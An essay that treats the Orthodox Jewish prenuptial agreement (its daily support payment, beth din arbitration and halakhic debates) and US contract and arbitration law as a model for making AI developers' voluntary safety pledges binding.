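# The Jewish Prenuptial Agreement as a Model for Binding AI Safety Pledges

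## What it takes for a promise to bind

Under Jewish law, a divorce requires a get, a bill of divorce that the husband must give willingly and the wife must accept. A wife who has not received one cannot remarry and is called an agunah in Hebrew. To guard against this, many Orthodox Jewish couples sign a prenuptial agreement that sets a daily payment the husband will owe if he later withholds the get. A beth din, or rabbinical court, decides whether he owes it, and the wife can go to civil court to collect.

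Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have also pledged to test their models for dangers and to protect or hold back any that prove dangerous. Several publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which safeguards a model needs given its capabilities.

Jewish prenuptial agreements and AI safety pledges have little in common except the problem of how people who mean to behave well can stop themselves from backing out when their incentives change. A bridegroom usually has no wish to trap his wife, but he may one day be in a bitter divorce. Likewise, an AI developer's managers may fully intend to keep their safeguards but later find themselves racing competitors. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two cases. The prenuptial agreement is a good place to start because it is a short contract with few parts.

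### Precommitment and time inconsistency

Precommitment is a step taken now that makes it hard or impossible to change course later. The standard example is Ulysses. In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns him about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and survive, so he plugs his rowers' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The economist Schelling's (1980) essay *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* uses Circe's warning as its epigraph and begins with people who quit smoking at New Year and relapse in January.

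Ulysses foresaw what economists call time inconsistency, in which the choice a person now prefers for a future occasion differs from the one he will prefer when it comes. People's wants often change without causing this problem, and Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, used a hotel room to show the difference. A traveller who knows he will want to watch the late movie normally asks for a room with a television, but one who has trouble with self-command asks for a room without one for that very reason, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

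The political theorist Jon Elster later separated the reasons people precommit from the devices they use. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, gives the reasons as passion, preference change and two varieties of time inconsistency. To precommit, people remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. Ulysses's ropes removed an option, whereas a daily payment only penalizes one, so the husband who signs can still break his word if he pays.

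Elster also came to doubt how much self-binding occurs in public life. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the change to a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors never try to bind themselves and only want to bind others. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. Ulysses, too, constrained others when he put wax in his crew's ears. A company's pledge could likewise be meant partly to bind rivals or the company's own future managers.

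Competition tempts frontier developers to break safety pledges because it rewards whoever drops a costly safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two racing firms, starting from the idea that if one slows down, the other will press ahead. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

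A developer can break its word even if its values stay the same, because a rival's move may change which action best serves those values. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12, 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, even at a cost. They may well have meant it, but it is harder to say what would hold any one of them to that position after it fell behind.

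### The six parts of a binding promise

A company that wants to bind itself cannot use ropes, as Ulysses did. *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article about constitutions, discusses what the equivalent might be for a political community, whose most powerful members must keep to rules that thwart their immediate interests. Private parties can bind themselves by contract, but only if they make the promise to someone else. "The promise requires an addressee," as Schelling put it. A promise to oneself isn't legally binding, because the person who made it can release himself at any moment. Schelling called this kind of promise a "vow," a term he took from the legal scholar Charles Fried, and noted that it has no standing at law.

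One of his examples is a man who checks into a weight-loss farm in America. The man cannot legally bind the management to hold him when he asks to leave, but he can enlist in the Army if he thinks the discipline would do him good. Enlistment is a contract, and the Army's own interest in keeping him matters as much as his signature. A lender will pursue an unpaid loan without prompting from the state, but nobody will enforce a man's vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast.

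Put Schelling's requirements together with what contract and arbitration law add, and a promise that binds seems to need six parts:

1. The other party is the person or body to whom the promisor owes the promise and who may demand performance.
2. The trigger is the event that brings the promised duty or remedy into force.
3. The judge is whoever decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether the promisor is in breach.
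4. The remedy is what the promisor must then pay or do.
5. The power to collect is the means of getting the remedy out of a promisor who refuses.
6. The amendment lock is a rule that stops the promisor from changing the promise alone.

Suppose a smoker bets a friend $1,000 that she will never smoke again. The friend is the other party, a cigarette is the trigger and the $1,000 is the remedy. The other elements are weaker. They have named no judge, and the friend may never see her smoke. Schelling wanted unambiguous tests for such cases, like body weight or cigarette stains. The friend may also never collect the money. With a real friend, Schelling observed, the stake is respect more than money, and with anyone else a large bet probably goes unpaid because no court will enforce it. Handing the money to a third party at the start could help. The only amendment lock is the friend's refusal to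 call off the bet, and the friend may give in after one bad evening.

A trigger that only the promisor can observe is weak for the same reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain a slower pace.

The amendment lock is probably the most awkward part to design. Schelling imagined someone who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes, then learns that he is terminally ill or that somebody has invented harmless tobacco. He ought to have a way out, but any way out he controls undoes the commitment. Legislatures guard against a related problem, impetuous decisions, by requiring delay, such as two readings of a bill or a gap between notice and action. Schelling also worried about coercion. If couples applying for a marriage licence could forswear divorce forever, he asked,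 who could believe that the choice was voluntary? AI developers usually have the opposite problem, in that their commitments have no lock. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, found that the labs revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and that when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

### What a court will enforce

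A contract needs at least two parties, each of whom normally gives or promises something. A company that posts a policy on its website makes a unilateral statement, and a reader has usually given nothing in return and acquired no right to it. Public statements can still have legal consequences. When the White House announced AI pledges in July 2023, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them. But the FTC chooses its cases, and a member of the public who relied on a pledge cannot make it act.

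Standing is the right to sue. In contract law, it generally belongs to the parties and to any third person they intended to benefit. Someone who would merely have been better off if the contract had been kept cannot sue. This is a serious limit for safety promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties and are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Most of the people a safety promise protects are therefore not parties to any contract that might contain it.

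Even a proper party cannot always collect the sum the contract names. American courts enforce liquidated damages, a sum for breach that the parties fix in advance, but not a penalty. The usual statement of the rule is section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. It requires the sum to be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving loss. According to the official comments, this is because contract remedies exist to compensate, not to punish. The parties get considerable latitude in their estimate when loss is very hard to prove, but a substantial sum is unenforceable if it is clear that no loss occurred.

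The Washington Court of Appeals applied the rule in *Lind Building Corp. v. Pacific Bellevue Developments* (1989). Lind had agreed to buy land for about $4.1 million, but kept asking for more time and paid for each extension. When the deal collapsed in May 1984, the seller held $250,000 of Lind's money, which it kept as liquidated damages. A month later, it contracted to sell the same land to someone else for $5.15 million. The court ordered the seller to return Lind's money. The $250,000 had accumulated from extension fees, so nobody had calculated it as a forecast of loss. The seller had lost little or nothing, and the costs it did claim, such as finance charges of about $1,429 a day, were easy to prove.

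The middle reason is open to dispute. The court conceded that some authority supports enforcing a valid clause even without actual loss, and that courts following the traditional view judge the estimate as of the day of signing. Washington's Supreme Court returned to that view in 1994, in *Watson v. Ingram*. Anyone drafting a daily payment would be wise to satisfy both tests by choosing a sum that looks like compensation both at signing and at breach.

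The parties may also choose their own judge by agreeing to arbitration, as couples do when they name a beth din. An arbitrator's decision, called an award, does not by itself allow the winner to seize a bank account. The winner must first have a court confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Arbitration* (2023), if the parties agreed that a court would enter judgment on the award, either of them may apply for confirmation within a year. The court must confirm the award unless it finds a reason to vacate or correct it. The grounds for vacating are narrow and cover fraud and corruption, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear material evidence, and arbitrators who exceed their powers, but not ordinary mistakes about the facts. The resulting judgment has the same force as any other court judgment.

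The Act also blocks some ways of stalling. If one side fails to name an arbitrator, a court appoints one at the other side's request. Arbitrators can summon witnesses and require them to bring documents, and a court can punish people who ignore the summons.

Many arbitration awards have to be confirmed in state court, because the Federal Arbitration Act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Rules That Federal Courts Retain Jurisdiction Over Cases Stayed* (2026). A party who only wants to confirm an award needs a separate basis for federal jurisdiction, such as an opponent from another state and more than $75,000 at stake. In May 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal court that has paused a lawsuit for arbitration may also confirm the resulting award.

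New York's statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Confirmation of award*, similarly requires a state court to confirm an award if a party applies within one year. In *Matter of Salamon v Friedman*, a New York appeal court threw out a $180,000 judgment and an order giving real estate to the winners of an arbitration, because they had applied for confirmation too late.

### When breach does not pay

Suppose the promisor cares only about money. Let q be the chance that the other party proves the breach and collects the sum, r the daily sum, d the number of days the breach lasts, and g the gain from breach. The promise holds when

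q × r × d > g

The left side is what the promisor can expect to pay. Suppose a supplier has promised a customer to keep up an inspection and owes $500 for each day without it. Dropping the inspection would bring a one-time gain of $90,000, and the customer has a 60% chance of proving the breach and collecting. Each day of breach then costs the supplier an expected $300, so the breach is profitable only if it lasts less than 300 days. If the chance of collecting were 20%, the break-even point would be 900 days.

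Suppose the gain also accrues by the day, because skipping the inspection saves $400 daily. Then d appears on both sides and cancels. The supplier compares $300 with $400 and can stay in breach forever. To change that, the daily sum would have to exceed $400 divided by 0.6, or about $667.

The penalty rule limits how much a contract can deter breach. Edlin and Schwartz, in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts*, describe the rule in terms of a damage multiplier, which is the agreed payment divided by the gain the other party expected from performance. Courts will enforce a multiplier of one or less and reject anything higher. If the missing inspection costs the customer $400 a day, a payment of $667 has a multiplier of about 1.7 and is therefore a penalty. A lawful payment can deter breach only when the gain from breach is less than q times the other party's expected loss.

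Edlin and Schwartz think the rule has no good justification. A court that orders a party to perform will punish disobedience as contempt, which probably harms that party more than a breach would have harmed the other side. Yet the parties may not write an equivalent threat into their own contract. Edlin and Schwartz propose that courts ask what purpose a high multiplier serves. The rule is still in statute for sales of goods, where the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-718* makes an unreasonably large sum void as a penalty. A drafter who cannot raise r can still raise q by using a trigger that outsiders can check, a judge who is already in place, or money that a third party holds from the start.

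The condition covers only court enforcement. A company may keep an unenforceable promise because customers and employees would otherwise leave, and a husband may give the get on the day his wife asks because he thinks it wrong to refuse. Such promises hold even when r is zero. The condition also leaves out harm to others, since it compares only the promisor's gain with the promisor's payment. This omission matters little while the promisor can still put things right. A husband who has withheld a get for a year can give it tomorrow, and the daily sum gives him a reason to. But a developer that releases the weights of a dangerous model, the numbers that let anyone run it, completes its breach in a day, and no later payment can bring the weights back.

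## How the Jewish prenuptial agreement works

My Jewish Learning's *Prenuptial Agreements* explains that a civil court in the United States can divorce a Jewish couple even if one of them objects, but that they stay married under Jewish law without a get. Until the wife has a get, an Orthodox rabbi will refuse to marry her to anyone else.

Either spouse can block a get. About a thousand years ago, the rabbinic authority Rabbeinu Gershom threatened to excommunicate any husband who divorced his wife against her will. But being refused a get hurts a wife far more than a husband. Biblical law allows a woman only one husband, so if she remarries without a get she commits adultery, and a child of the new marriage is a mamzer, who may marry only another mamzer or a convert. For a man, only a rabbinic rule forbids a second wife, and a hundred rabbis from three countries can together excuse him from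 it. An agunah cannot apply for such a dispensation, though in *The BDA Prenup*, a polemic against the agreement, Rabbi Yehoishophot Oliver objects that they are rare and very hard for men to obtain.

A husband can therefore withhold the get to win concessions in the civil divorce, such as a larger share of the savings or lower child support. His wife may agree because she wants to remarry in her own community. According to the Hadassah-Brandeis Institute, women in this position may feel compelled to give up their own and their children's rights under American family law. The lawyer Marc Stern, in *A Legal Guide to the Prenuptial Agreement*, calls this religious blackmail, though he adds that some people in bitter divorces mainly want to spite each other.

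When Jewish communities governed themselves, a beth din could have a defiant husband ostracized. An American beth din has little power over most people and cannot even make a husband attend a hearing. In Israel, by contrast, rabbinical courts are state courts with sole authority over Jewish divorce.

### Why a fine would not work

The simplest contract would contain a promise to give a get and a fine for breaking it. Jewish law has objections to both halves.

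A bare promise to give a get is a kinyan devarim, an agreement without substance, because nothing tangible changes hands. Rabbi J. David Bleich writes in *A Suggested Antenuptial Agreement* that the vast majority of rabbinic authorities do not consider such a promise binding. Naming a sum of money solves that problem but creates another. Few grooms expect to refuse their wives a divorce, so a promise to pay if they do may be an asmakhta, a conditional promise that does not bind because the person who made it never seriously expected to pay.

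A fine can also violate the rule against coerced gets, under which a get that a husband gives under improper compulsion is void. A contract that leads to a void get does more harm than one that leads to no get at all, because the wife believes she is free, remarries, and may then learn that her new children are mamzerim.

Jewish law does permit force in rare cases where the husband has a duty to divorce. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, reasoned that such a husband really wants to obey the rabbis and that a beating only drives out the inclination that stops him. Most failed marriages do not qualify. In those, according to Rabbi Yona Reiss (2024), in *The Halakhic Prenuptial Agreement*, a beth din may use moral persuasion or deny the husband benefits, but may not penalize him. (*Halakhic* means "according to Jewish law.")

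Authorities disagree about whether a get is valid when the husband gives it under a penalty he chose himself. Joseph Karo, who wrote the standard code of Jewish law in the sixteenth century, held that it is invalid. Moses Isserles, known as the Rema, disagreed in his notes on the code, since the husband could always pay the fine and go on withholding the get. But even the Rema accepted such a get only after the fact and advised releasing the husband from the penalty first. Some later authorities rejected his view altogether. If a wife's agreement relied on the Rema's view, the validity of her second marriage would depend on a disputed opinion.

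Jewish law and American contract law both ban penalties, so the drafter has to use a sum that someone would owe for a reason other than punishment.

### Where the design came from

Jewish marriage contracts had long contained a fixed sum for daily support. Medieval communities in Speyer, Worms and Mainz adopted a rule that if a couple separated, the husband would pay his wife this sum each day and both would take their dispute to a named beth din. The *Nachalat Shiva*, a seventeenth-century collection of Jewish legal documents, preserves the form. The arrangement was meant to restore peace in the home, and the money supported the wife in the meantime.

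The other half of the design came from Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, one of the leading Orthodox authorities of the twentieth century. He approved a clause in which both spouses agree to appear before a named beth din if either asks for a get, and to obey if it rules that the husband should give one. The clause compels the husband only to attend, which Jewish law allows. Feinstein also saw that secular courts would respect it as an arbitration agreement. The clause's weakness, according to My Jewish Learning's *Three Prenuptial Agreements That Just Might Work*, is that it puts no pressure on a husband who attends but ignores the ruling.

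Several attempts to add that pressure failed. *Ensuring the Power of the Beth Din* (Fernands, 2022) describes a form that Rabbis Saul Berman and Abner Weiss drafted in 1984, in which the husband promised to give a get after a civil divorce and to pay fixed liquidated damages if he refused. The Rabbinical Council of America, the main organization of Modern Orthodox rabbis, endorsed the form but soon withdrew its support because of religious objections. In 1983, Rabbi Bezalel Zolti, the chief rabbi of Jerusalem, had proposed that a husband pay support if the couple had already divorced in civil court. Other rabbis objected that the wife might have obtained the civil divorce against her husband's wishes, when the marriage could still have been saved, and that he would then owe her nothing under Jewish law.

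Rabbi Mordechai Willig of the Beth Din of America combined Feinstein's arbitration clause with the old daily support payment. Willig dates the agreement to 1992 in *The Prenuptial Agreement*, while Fernands gives 1996. The earlier date fits better, since the Rabbinical Council urged its members in June 1993 to use a two-part agreement of this kind at every wedding. My Jewish Learning attributes the 1993 version, with a payment of $100 a day, to Rabbi Zalman Nechemia Goldberg of Jerusalem. Reiss lists Goldberg among the endorsers of Willig's agreement.

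### The terms

The Beth Din of America issues several versions of the form, most with much the same wording. Its postnuptial version (Beth Din of America, 2018) is for couples who are already married, and its reciprocal version (Beth Din of America, 2024) places a payment duty on both spouses. Canada has its own form, the *Agreement to Foster Mutual Respect and Remove Barriers to Religious Re-Marriage* (2026).

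**Arbitration.** The couple agree that if a dispute leads them to live apart, they will submit to binding arbitration by the Beth Din of America. Its panel has sole authority over the get and the couple's other Jewish marriage contracts. It also decides any challenge to the agreement, including a husband's claim that the contract is void. If he fails to appear after reasonable notice, the panel can rule without him. A spouse who breaks the agreement must pay the other's costs of enforcing it, including attorneys' fees. Couples may sign optional paragraphs that let the panel divide their property or decide custody, although many states give their own courts final authority over custody.

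Some critics see the arbitration clause as the agreement's real purpose. Couples could originally sign the support promise without it, but a 2013 revision merged the two. Fernands argues that the rabbis designed the agreement to keep their authority over women who were turning to civil courts. The law review article *Sign at Your Own Risk* similarly concluded that the agreement's direct effect is to expand the power of rabbinical courts. Willig writes that a wife who first seeks support in a secular court may forfeit her claim to the daily payment.

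**Support.** The husband commits to paying his wife $150 a day in support from the date they stop living together, "for whatever reasons," for as long as they remain married under Jewish law. He owes the money even if she has a salary. The daily amount rises each year with US consumer prices, starting from the signing in the postnuptial version and from the wedding in the reciprocal version. At 3% annual inflation, if the couple separated after ten years, he would initially owe about $202 a day.

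The support clause never mentions a get. The payment stops when the religious marriage ends, and a living husband usually ends it by giving a get. The omission is deliberate, because the *Torat Gittin*, a commentary on divorce law, holds that a husband's wish to escape a debt does not invalidate his get as long as nobody has expressly tied the debt to the get.

Jewish law traditionally pairs a husband's duty to support his wife with his right to her earnings. In the agreement, the husband waives that right for any period in which she is entitled to the daily payment of $150. Otherwise he could pay her and then claim her wages.

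**When the debt begins.** The husband declares that he takes on the obligation "now" (*me'achshav* in Hebrew) and that he has confirmed it in an esteemed beth din by a kinyan, a formal act of commitment. In the kinyan that My Jewish Learning describes, the rabbi hands the groom an object, such as a pen, and he lifts it. These steps are meant to answer the objection from asmakhta, that a man who says "if we separate, I will pay" may be counting on never separating. Under the agreement he owes the debt from the moment he signs, and only the payments wait for a separation, much as a borrower owes a mortgage before the first instalment is due.

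According to Reiss, many authorities accept the word "now" as sufficient, and under the Rema's rule a groom can acknowledge an esteemed beth din without standing in front of one. Rabbi Yosef Shalom Elyashiv also argued, in another context, that people mean the promises they make in order to marry, because the marriage follows at once. The ketubah, the traditional marriage contract, depends on the same reasoning, since it too commits the groom to a payment on divorce or death. Kinyan devarim, the objection that a promise merely to perform an act isn't binding, is easier to answer because the husband has promised a definite sum of money.

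The couple also accept in advance whichever minority opinions of Jewish law the beth din needs to make the agreement work. That should stop a husband from searching the literature for one authority who would release him from it.

**Notice.** In early versions the debt began on the day of separation, even if neither spouse had asked for a get. A couple who separated and spent a year in counselling could then find that the husband owed the wife more than $50,000. In May 2008 the Beth Din of America added a waiver that bars the wife from collecting for any day before she tries to notify her husband in writing, with her signature notarized, that she intends to claim. The 2018 form keeps that rule. In the version for Israel (Beth Din of America, 2024), a summons to the beth din also starts the debt. The reciprocal version has no notice clause.

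The husband's obligation ends if he has complied but his wife refuses to appear before the beth din or to follow its decision or recommendation. She therefore cannot turn down a get and keep collecting the payments. In the reciprocal version, each spouse owes the other $150 a day, and the two debts cancel out while both cooperate. If either spouse defies the beth din, that spouse still owes the daily amount, but the other's debt ends. Oliver, who dislikes almost everything else about the agreement, calls this version far more reasonable and humane.

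**Fairness.** The panel may decide by Jewish law or by a form of settlement close to it, *peshara krova la-din*, in which the judges consider what is fair. Willig thinks the panel should use this power to excuse a husband who acted in good faith, such as while both spouses were trying mediation. He adds that Jewish law sometimes puts the purpose of a condition above its wording. In a case from the Talmud, a man marries a woman on condition that he show her a plot of land. If he shows her somebody else's land, they are not married, even though he literally did what he said.

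Reiss writes that the agreement now also lets the panel lower the daily sum for a family that lives on less. The Israeli form includes this provision explicitly. The 2018 postnuptial form and the 2024 reciprocal form do not, so a panel using either would presumably have to rely on its general power to do equity.

None of the forms lets the husband withdraw on his own, but he can accidentally end the protection the agreement gives his wife. *Halakhic Prenuptial Agreement*, a guidance document for rabbis, warns that many civil prenuptial contracts contain standard language cancelling all earlier agreements. For couples who want a single contract, the Beth Din of America's *Recommended Language For Inclusion in a General Prenuptial Agreement* supplies terms that a lawyer can insert.

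Under the guidance document, rabbis should also have couples sign weeks or months before the wedding, because a last-minute signature makes it easier to claim duress. Couples still face some pressure, because some rabbis require the agreement before they will perform a wedding, according to WomensLaw, a legal information site. But a general requirement also spares the bride an awkward conversation, because if only worried brides asked for the agreement, asking would imply that she distrusted the groom.

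### What a delay costs

Suppose a couple separate on January 1 and the wife sends her notarized notice on March 1. Her husband says he will give the get if she gives up $40,000 of their savings. He holds out for 300 days after the notice, until December 26. Leaving inflation aside, he then owes

300 × $150 = $45,000

She has waived the $8,850 for the 59 days before the notice. If she now concedes the $40,000, he is still $5,000 worse off than if he had given the get on March 1. He reached the break-even point on day 267. Without the agreement, he could have waited at no cost until she gave in.

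The payment also gives her less reason to accept a bad settlement, because every month he waits adds about $4,500 to what he owes her.

This arithmetic depends on her collecting the money. If he thinks she has only a 60% chance of doing so, each day costs him an expected $90 and he breaks even after about 445 days. He may also demand that she forgive the debt as a condition of giving the get. The law professor Michael Broyde, a rabbi and former director of the Beth Din of America, considers it legitimate for a wife to offer to forgive the payments in return for a get. A desperate wife might forgive the $45,000 and concede the $40,000 as well.

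A flat rate is also less effective when the stakes are large. A husband who hopes to extract $400,000 could hold out for more than seven years before the payments exceeded that sum, and one who acts from spite may not be weighing the money at all. Oliver complains that the flat rate is unfair to poor husbands because they must give in quickly, while rich ones can afford to wait, and so have less time to save their marriages. A wife facing a rich and vindictive husband would complain instead that he has too much time.

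### Is the payment still coercion?

In 2015 Rabbi Moshe Sternbuch, who heads a strictly Orthodox rabbinical court in Israel, ruled that it was. Broyde sets out Sternbuch's arguments at length before answering them.

Sternbuch's central point is that the husband, the wife and the beth din all know that the debt exists to force the get. He cites the Chazon Ish, a twentieth-century authority who limited the *Torat Gittin*'s lenient rule. On this view, keeping the debt and the get separate on paper does not help if all the parties understand the debt's purpose.

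Sternbuch also doubts that the husband ever consented. He cites a sixteenth-century ruling about a man who swore to obey an arbitrator and was then told to divorce his wife. Under that ruling, enforcing the oath would have been coercion, because the man may not have thought of divorce when he swore it. Sternbuch argues that a bridegroom may likewise sign without imagining that he will separate. This seems the weaker argument, because the man in the old case had sworn to obey whatever the arbitrator decided, whereas the bridegroom signs a text that names both the separation and the daily sum. Reiss adds that Jewish law treats anyone who signs a document as having understood it.

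Finally, Sternbuch thought $150 a day was more than a reasonable person could pay. Jewish law excuses debtors who cannot pay, so a beth din that pressed a husband in that position would be extorting money he did not owe. A get that he gave to escape the demand would be void.

Broyde replies that Sternbuch has mistaken a support agreement for a fine. A Jewish husband must support his wife while they are married, and the agreement only sets the amount and makes the duty enforceable. If he finds it burdensome to support a woman he no longer lives with, he can end the burden by divorcing her, but he would owe her support even without the agreement. Broyde cites two medieval rulings. In one, a community refused to help free a jailed husband until he gave his wife a get. In the other, a wife's family offered to pay the debts for which her husband was in prison if he would divorce her. Both gets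 were valid because the husband had been jailed for reasons unrelated to the get. Bleich had made the same defence of an earlier support agreement in 1981. He wrote that if a duty of support that ends only with a get amounted to coercion, no Jewish divorce would be valid.

The reply is good, but less straightforward than Broyde makes it sound. The prisoners' debts and offences had nothing to do with divorce, whereas the rabbis who drafted this agreement wanted husbands to give gets. Willig says openly that the obligation is meant as an incentive and that the text is "appropriately silent" about this. He also concedes that the obligation departs significantly from the classical duty. Without the agreement, a husband who was not to blame for the separation would owe no support after it, and a wife who blamed him would have to prove it. My Jewish Learning describes the payment in Goldberg's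 version as a separate financial arrangement, an estimate of what a second household costs. The defence therefore needs, besides the husband's existing duty, the *Torat Gittin*'s view that he may voluntarily take on support he would not otherwise owe, and a sum that resembles support.

Broyde's evidence for the size of the payment is fairly strong for the couples he has in mind. He cites a compilation of living costs in 38 American zip codes with many Orthodox residents, which come to around $150 a day for one woman, or just under $55,000 a year. He considers this manageable for husbands with six-figure salaries. He grants that Sternbuch may be right about much poorer communities, where the same payment would amount to a fine. The Israeli form sets the daily payment at $75.

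This reasoning limits how far anyone can strengthen the agreement. The guidance document for rabbis advises keeping the amount at $150 because a higher one could create a religious problem, though it allows $175 or even $200 for couples who live more expensively. A sum large enough to pressure a very rich husband would probably no longer look like his wife's living expenses, and the resulting get could then be challenged.

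Rabbi Asher Weiss, who endorsed the agreement, relies as a last resort on the Rema's opinion that a get given under a self-imposed penalty is valid after the fact. Sternbuch would not accept that argument. The dispute mainly puts the wife at risk, because a later beth din that sided with Sternbuch could treat her as still married to her first husband.

Oliver's main objection is about marriages that might have survived. A husband who delays because he hopes for a reconciliation owes the same $150 as one who wants money, and his wife, who may need the income, has a reason to claim it before she has made up her mind. Willig's grounds for leniency help when both spouses have agreed to wait, but not when only the husband wants to. Broyde answers by citing Feinstein's ruling that neither spouse may withhold the get once a beth din finds that peace between them is impossible, which leaves the beth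 din to judge when a marriage is over.

Some rabbis accept the agreement in America and oppose its counterpart in Israel. Radzyner (2018), in *Jewish Law, State, and Social Reality*, knew of no Israeli rabbinical judge who had publicly supported the Israeli version, although four prominent Israeli rabbis had approved the American one. He attributes the difference largely to the position of the courts. Israeli judges have a monopoly on Jewish divorce, so they can be strict about any doubtful get, and they see a private contract as a threat to their authority. In America, the same kind of contract may be the only reason a husband has to appear before a beth din.

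## The prenuptial agreement in court and in practice

A beth din's ruling that a husband owes his wife $150 a day has little practical effect unless a civil court will enforce it, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars civil courts from deciding questions of religious doctrine. A husband who does not want to pay can therefore argue that the contract is a religious document that no civil judge may enforce.

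### The religion objection

New York's highest court ruled on that defence about a decade before the Beth Din of America's form appeared. Boaz and Susan Avitzur married in 1966 and signed a ketubah from the Conservative movement, a less traditional branch of Judaism than Orthodoxy. The ketubah authorized the movement's beth din to summon either spouse at the other's request and to set compensation if that spouse did not appear. The couple divorced in civil court in 1978. When Boaz refused to appear before the beth din, Susan asked a court to order him to do so. She did not ask for money or for an order that he give her a get.

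In *Avitzur v. Avitzur* (1983), the New York Court of Appeals let the wife's suit go ahead by four votes to three. The majority applied "neutral principles of law," an approach the US Supreme Court had already approved for religious disputes, in which a judge uses secular rules without deciding questions of doctrine. The majority reasoned that the husband had agreed to take a dispute to a particular forum, much as people do when they sign an arbitration clause, and that a judge could enforce that agreement without taking a position on Jewish divorce.

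The three dissenters doubted that anyone could separate the promise from the religion so cleanly. The spouses disagreed about whether the wife's request was enough to oblige the husband to appear before the beth din, or whether the beth din had to summon him, and her evidence was a rabbi's opinion about Jewish law. The dissenters also thought everyone knew that the real aim of the suit was a religious divorce. Their first objection is fair against a loosely worded ketubah but has less force against a contract that states a daily sum and the date on which the debt begins.

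A Connecticut court considered such a contract in 2012. In June 2001 Rachel and Eben Light had signed the support promise of $100 a day from an early version of the Beth Din of America's agreement, but not the separate arbitration document. After several years of separation without a get, she sued for the money, and he argued that a secular court could not constitutionally enforce the promise. According to Religion Clause's *Civil Court May Enforce Pre-Nup Penalizing Husband For Failing To Grant Wife* (2013), the court held on December 6, 2012, that it could decide whether he owed a specified sum without evaluating any religious teaching. It treated the payments as spousal support, a secular obligation he had taken on by contract.

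The Forward's *In Victory for ‘Chained’ Wives, Court Upholds Orthodox Prenuptial Agreement* put the debt at about $110,000 before inflation, assuming the couple had separated three years earlier. Observers told the newspaper that the ruling was probably the first published opinion on the agreement in its roughly 20 years of use. But the judge had decided only that he could hear the claim, and the husband appealed. Susan Weiss, in *Prenups Meant to Solve the Problem of the Agunah*, describes the ruling as a refusal to dismiss Rachel Light's petition. Weiss thinks it prompted the rabbis to merge the two documents in 2013, which closed the direct route to civil court that Light had used.

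### Collecting the money

In a later case, *Esther L. v Chaim L* (2020), a wife went through every stage of the agreement's procedure. The case came before the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name. The couple had signed the agreement in August 2003 and married a month later. The wife sued for divorce in 2016, and in March 2017 the court ordered her husband to arbitrate before the Beth Din of America. In June 2018 the panel told him to give the get promptly. By March 2019 he still had not done so, and the panel awarded her support of $204.89 a day, which was the original $150 adjusted for inflation. He owed support for 407 days, or $83,390.23.

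The panel had an unusually good way to collect because the couple had also let it divide their property, and that division required the wife to pay the husband $135,000. The panel ordered her to place the $51,609.77 that remained after the arrears in escrow with the beth din. Because this money never reached the husband, he could no longer avoid the debt by hiding it. Each month the wife would draw her continuing support from the fund, and the husband would receive whatever was left on the day he gave the get. At $204.89 a day, the fund would last about 252 days.

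He did not oppose her application, and in March 2020 the court confirmed all the financial terms. Getting from the divorce suit to a judgment had taken her more than three years.

Courts also tend to leave a beth din's financial decisions alone. In *Kairey v Hirsch*, a 2026 appeal in the New York Appellate Division, a trial judge had shortened an arbitrated child support obligation to end when the child turned 21. According to AppealMate's summary of what appears to be the same case, the higher court restored the beth din's original term, which ran until the child turned 24 or married, whichever came first.

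Documents that leave more to religious law have fared worse. In *Tilsen v. Benson*, a Connecticut husband relied on a ketubah in which the spouses agreed to divorce "according to Torah law." His wife's law firm, Broder Orland Murray & DeMattie, recounts the case in *Partner Sarah E. Murray on Winning Side After Connecticut Supreme Court Refuses*. He argued that the phrase protected his inherited and premarital property and excused him from paying alimony after 30 years of marriage, but both the trial court and the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce it. To rule for him, a judge would have had to interpret Torah law on marital property, whereas the judge in *Light* only had to multiply a daily rate by the number of days.

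Naming a figure does not guarantee that a court will enforce it, however. The Jewish Press' *Is a Ketubah an Enforceable Contract in American Courts* describes *Cohen v. Cohen*, in which a New York trial judge refused to enforce a ketubah's payment of about $50,000, partly because he considered the ketubah a religious document. A claim can also fail because the couple skipped a formality. In the New York Appellate Division's *Khan v Hasan* (2023), a wife lost a $50,000 payment under an Islamic marriage agreement because the spouses had not formally acknowledged the agreement, as New York requires for every nuptial agreement. A Jewish spouse with an unacknowledged agreement would presumably lose too.

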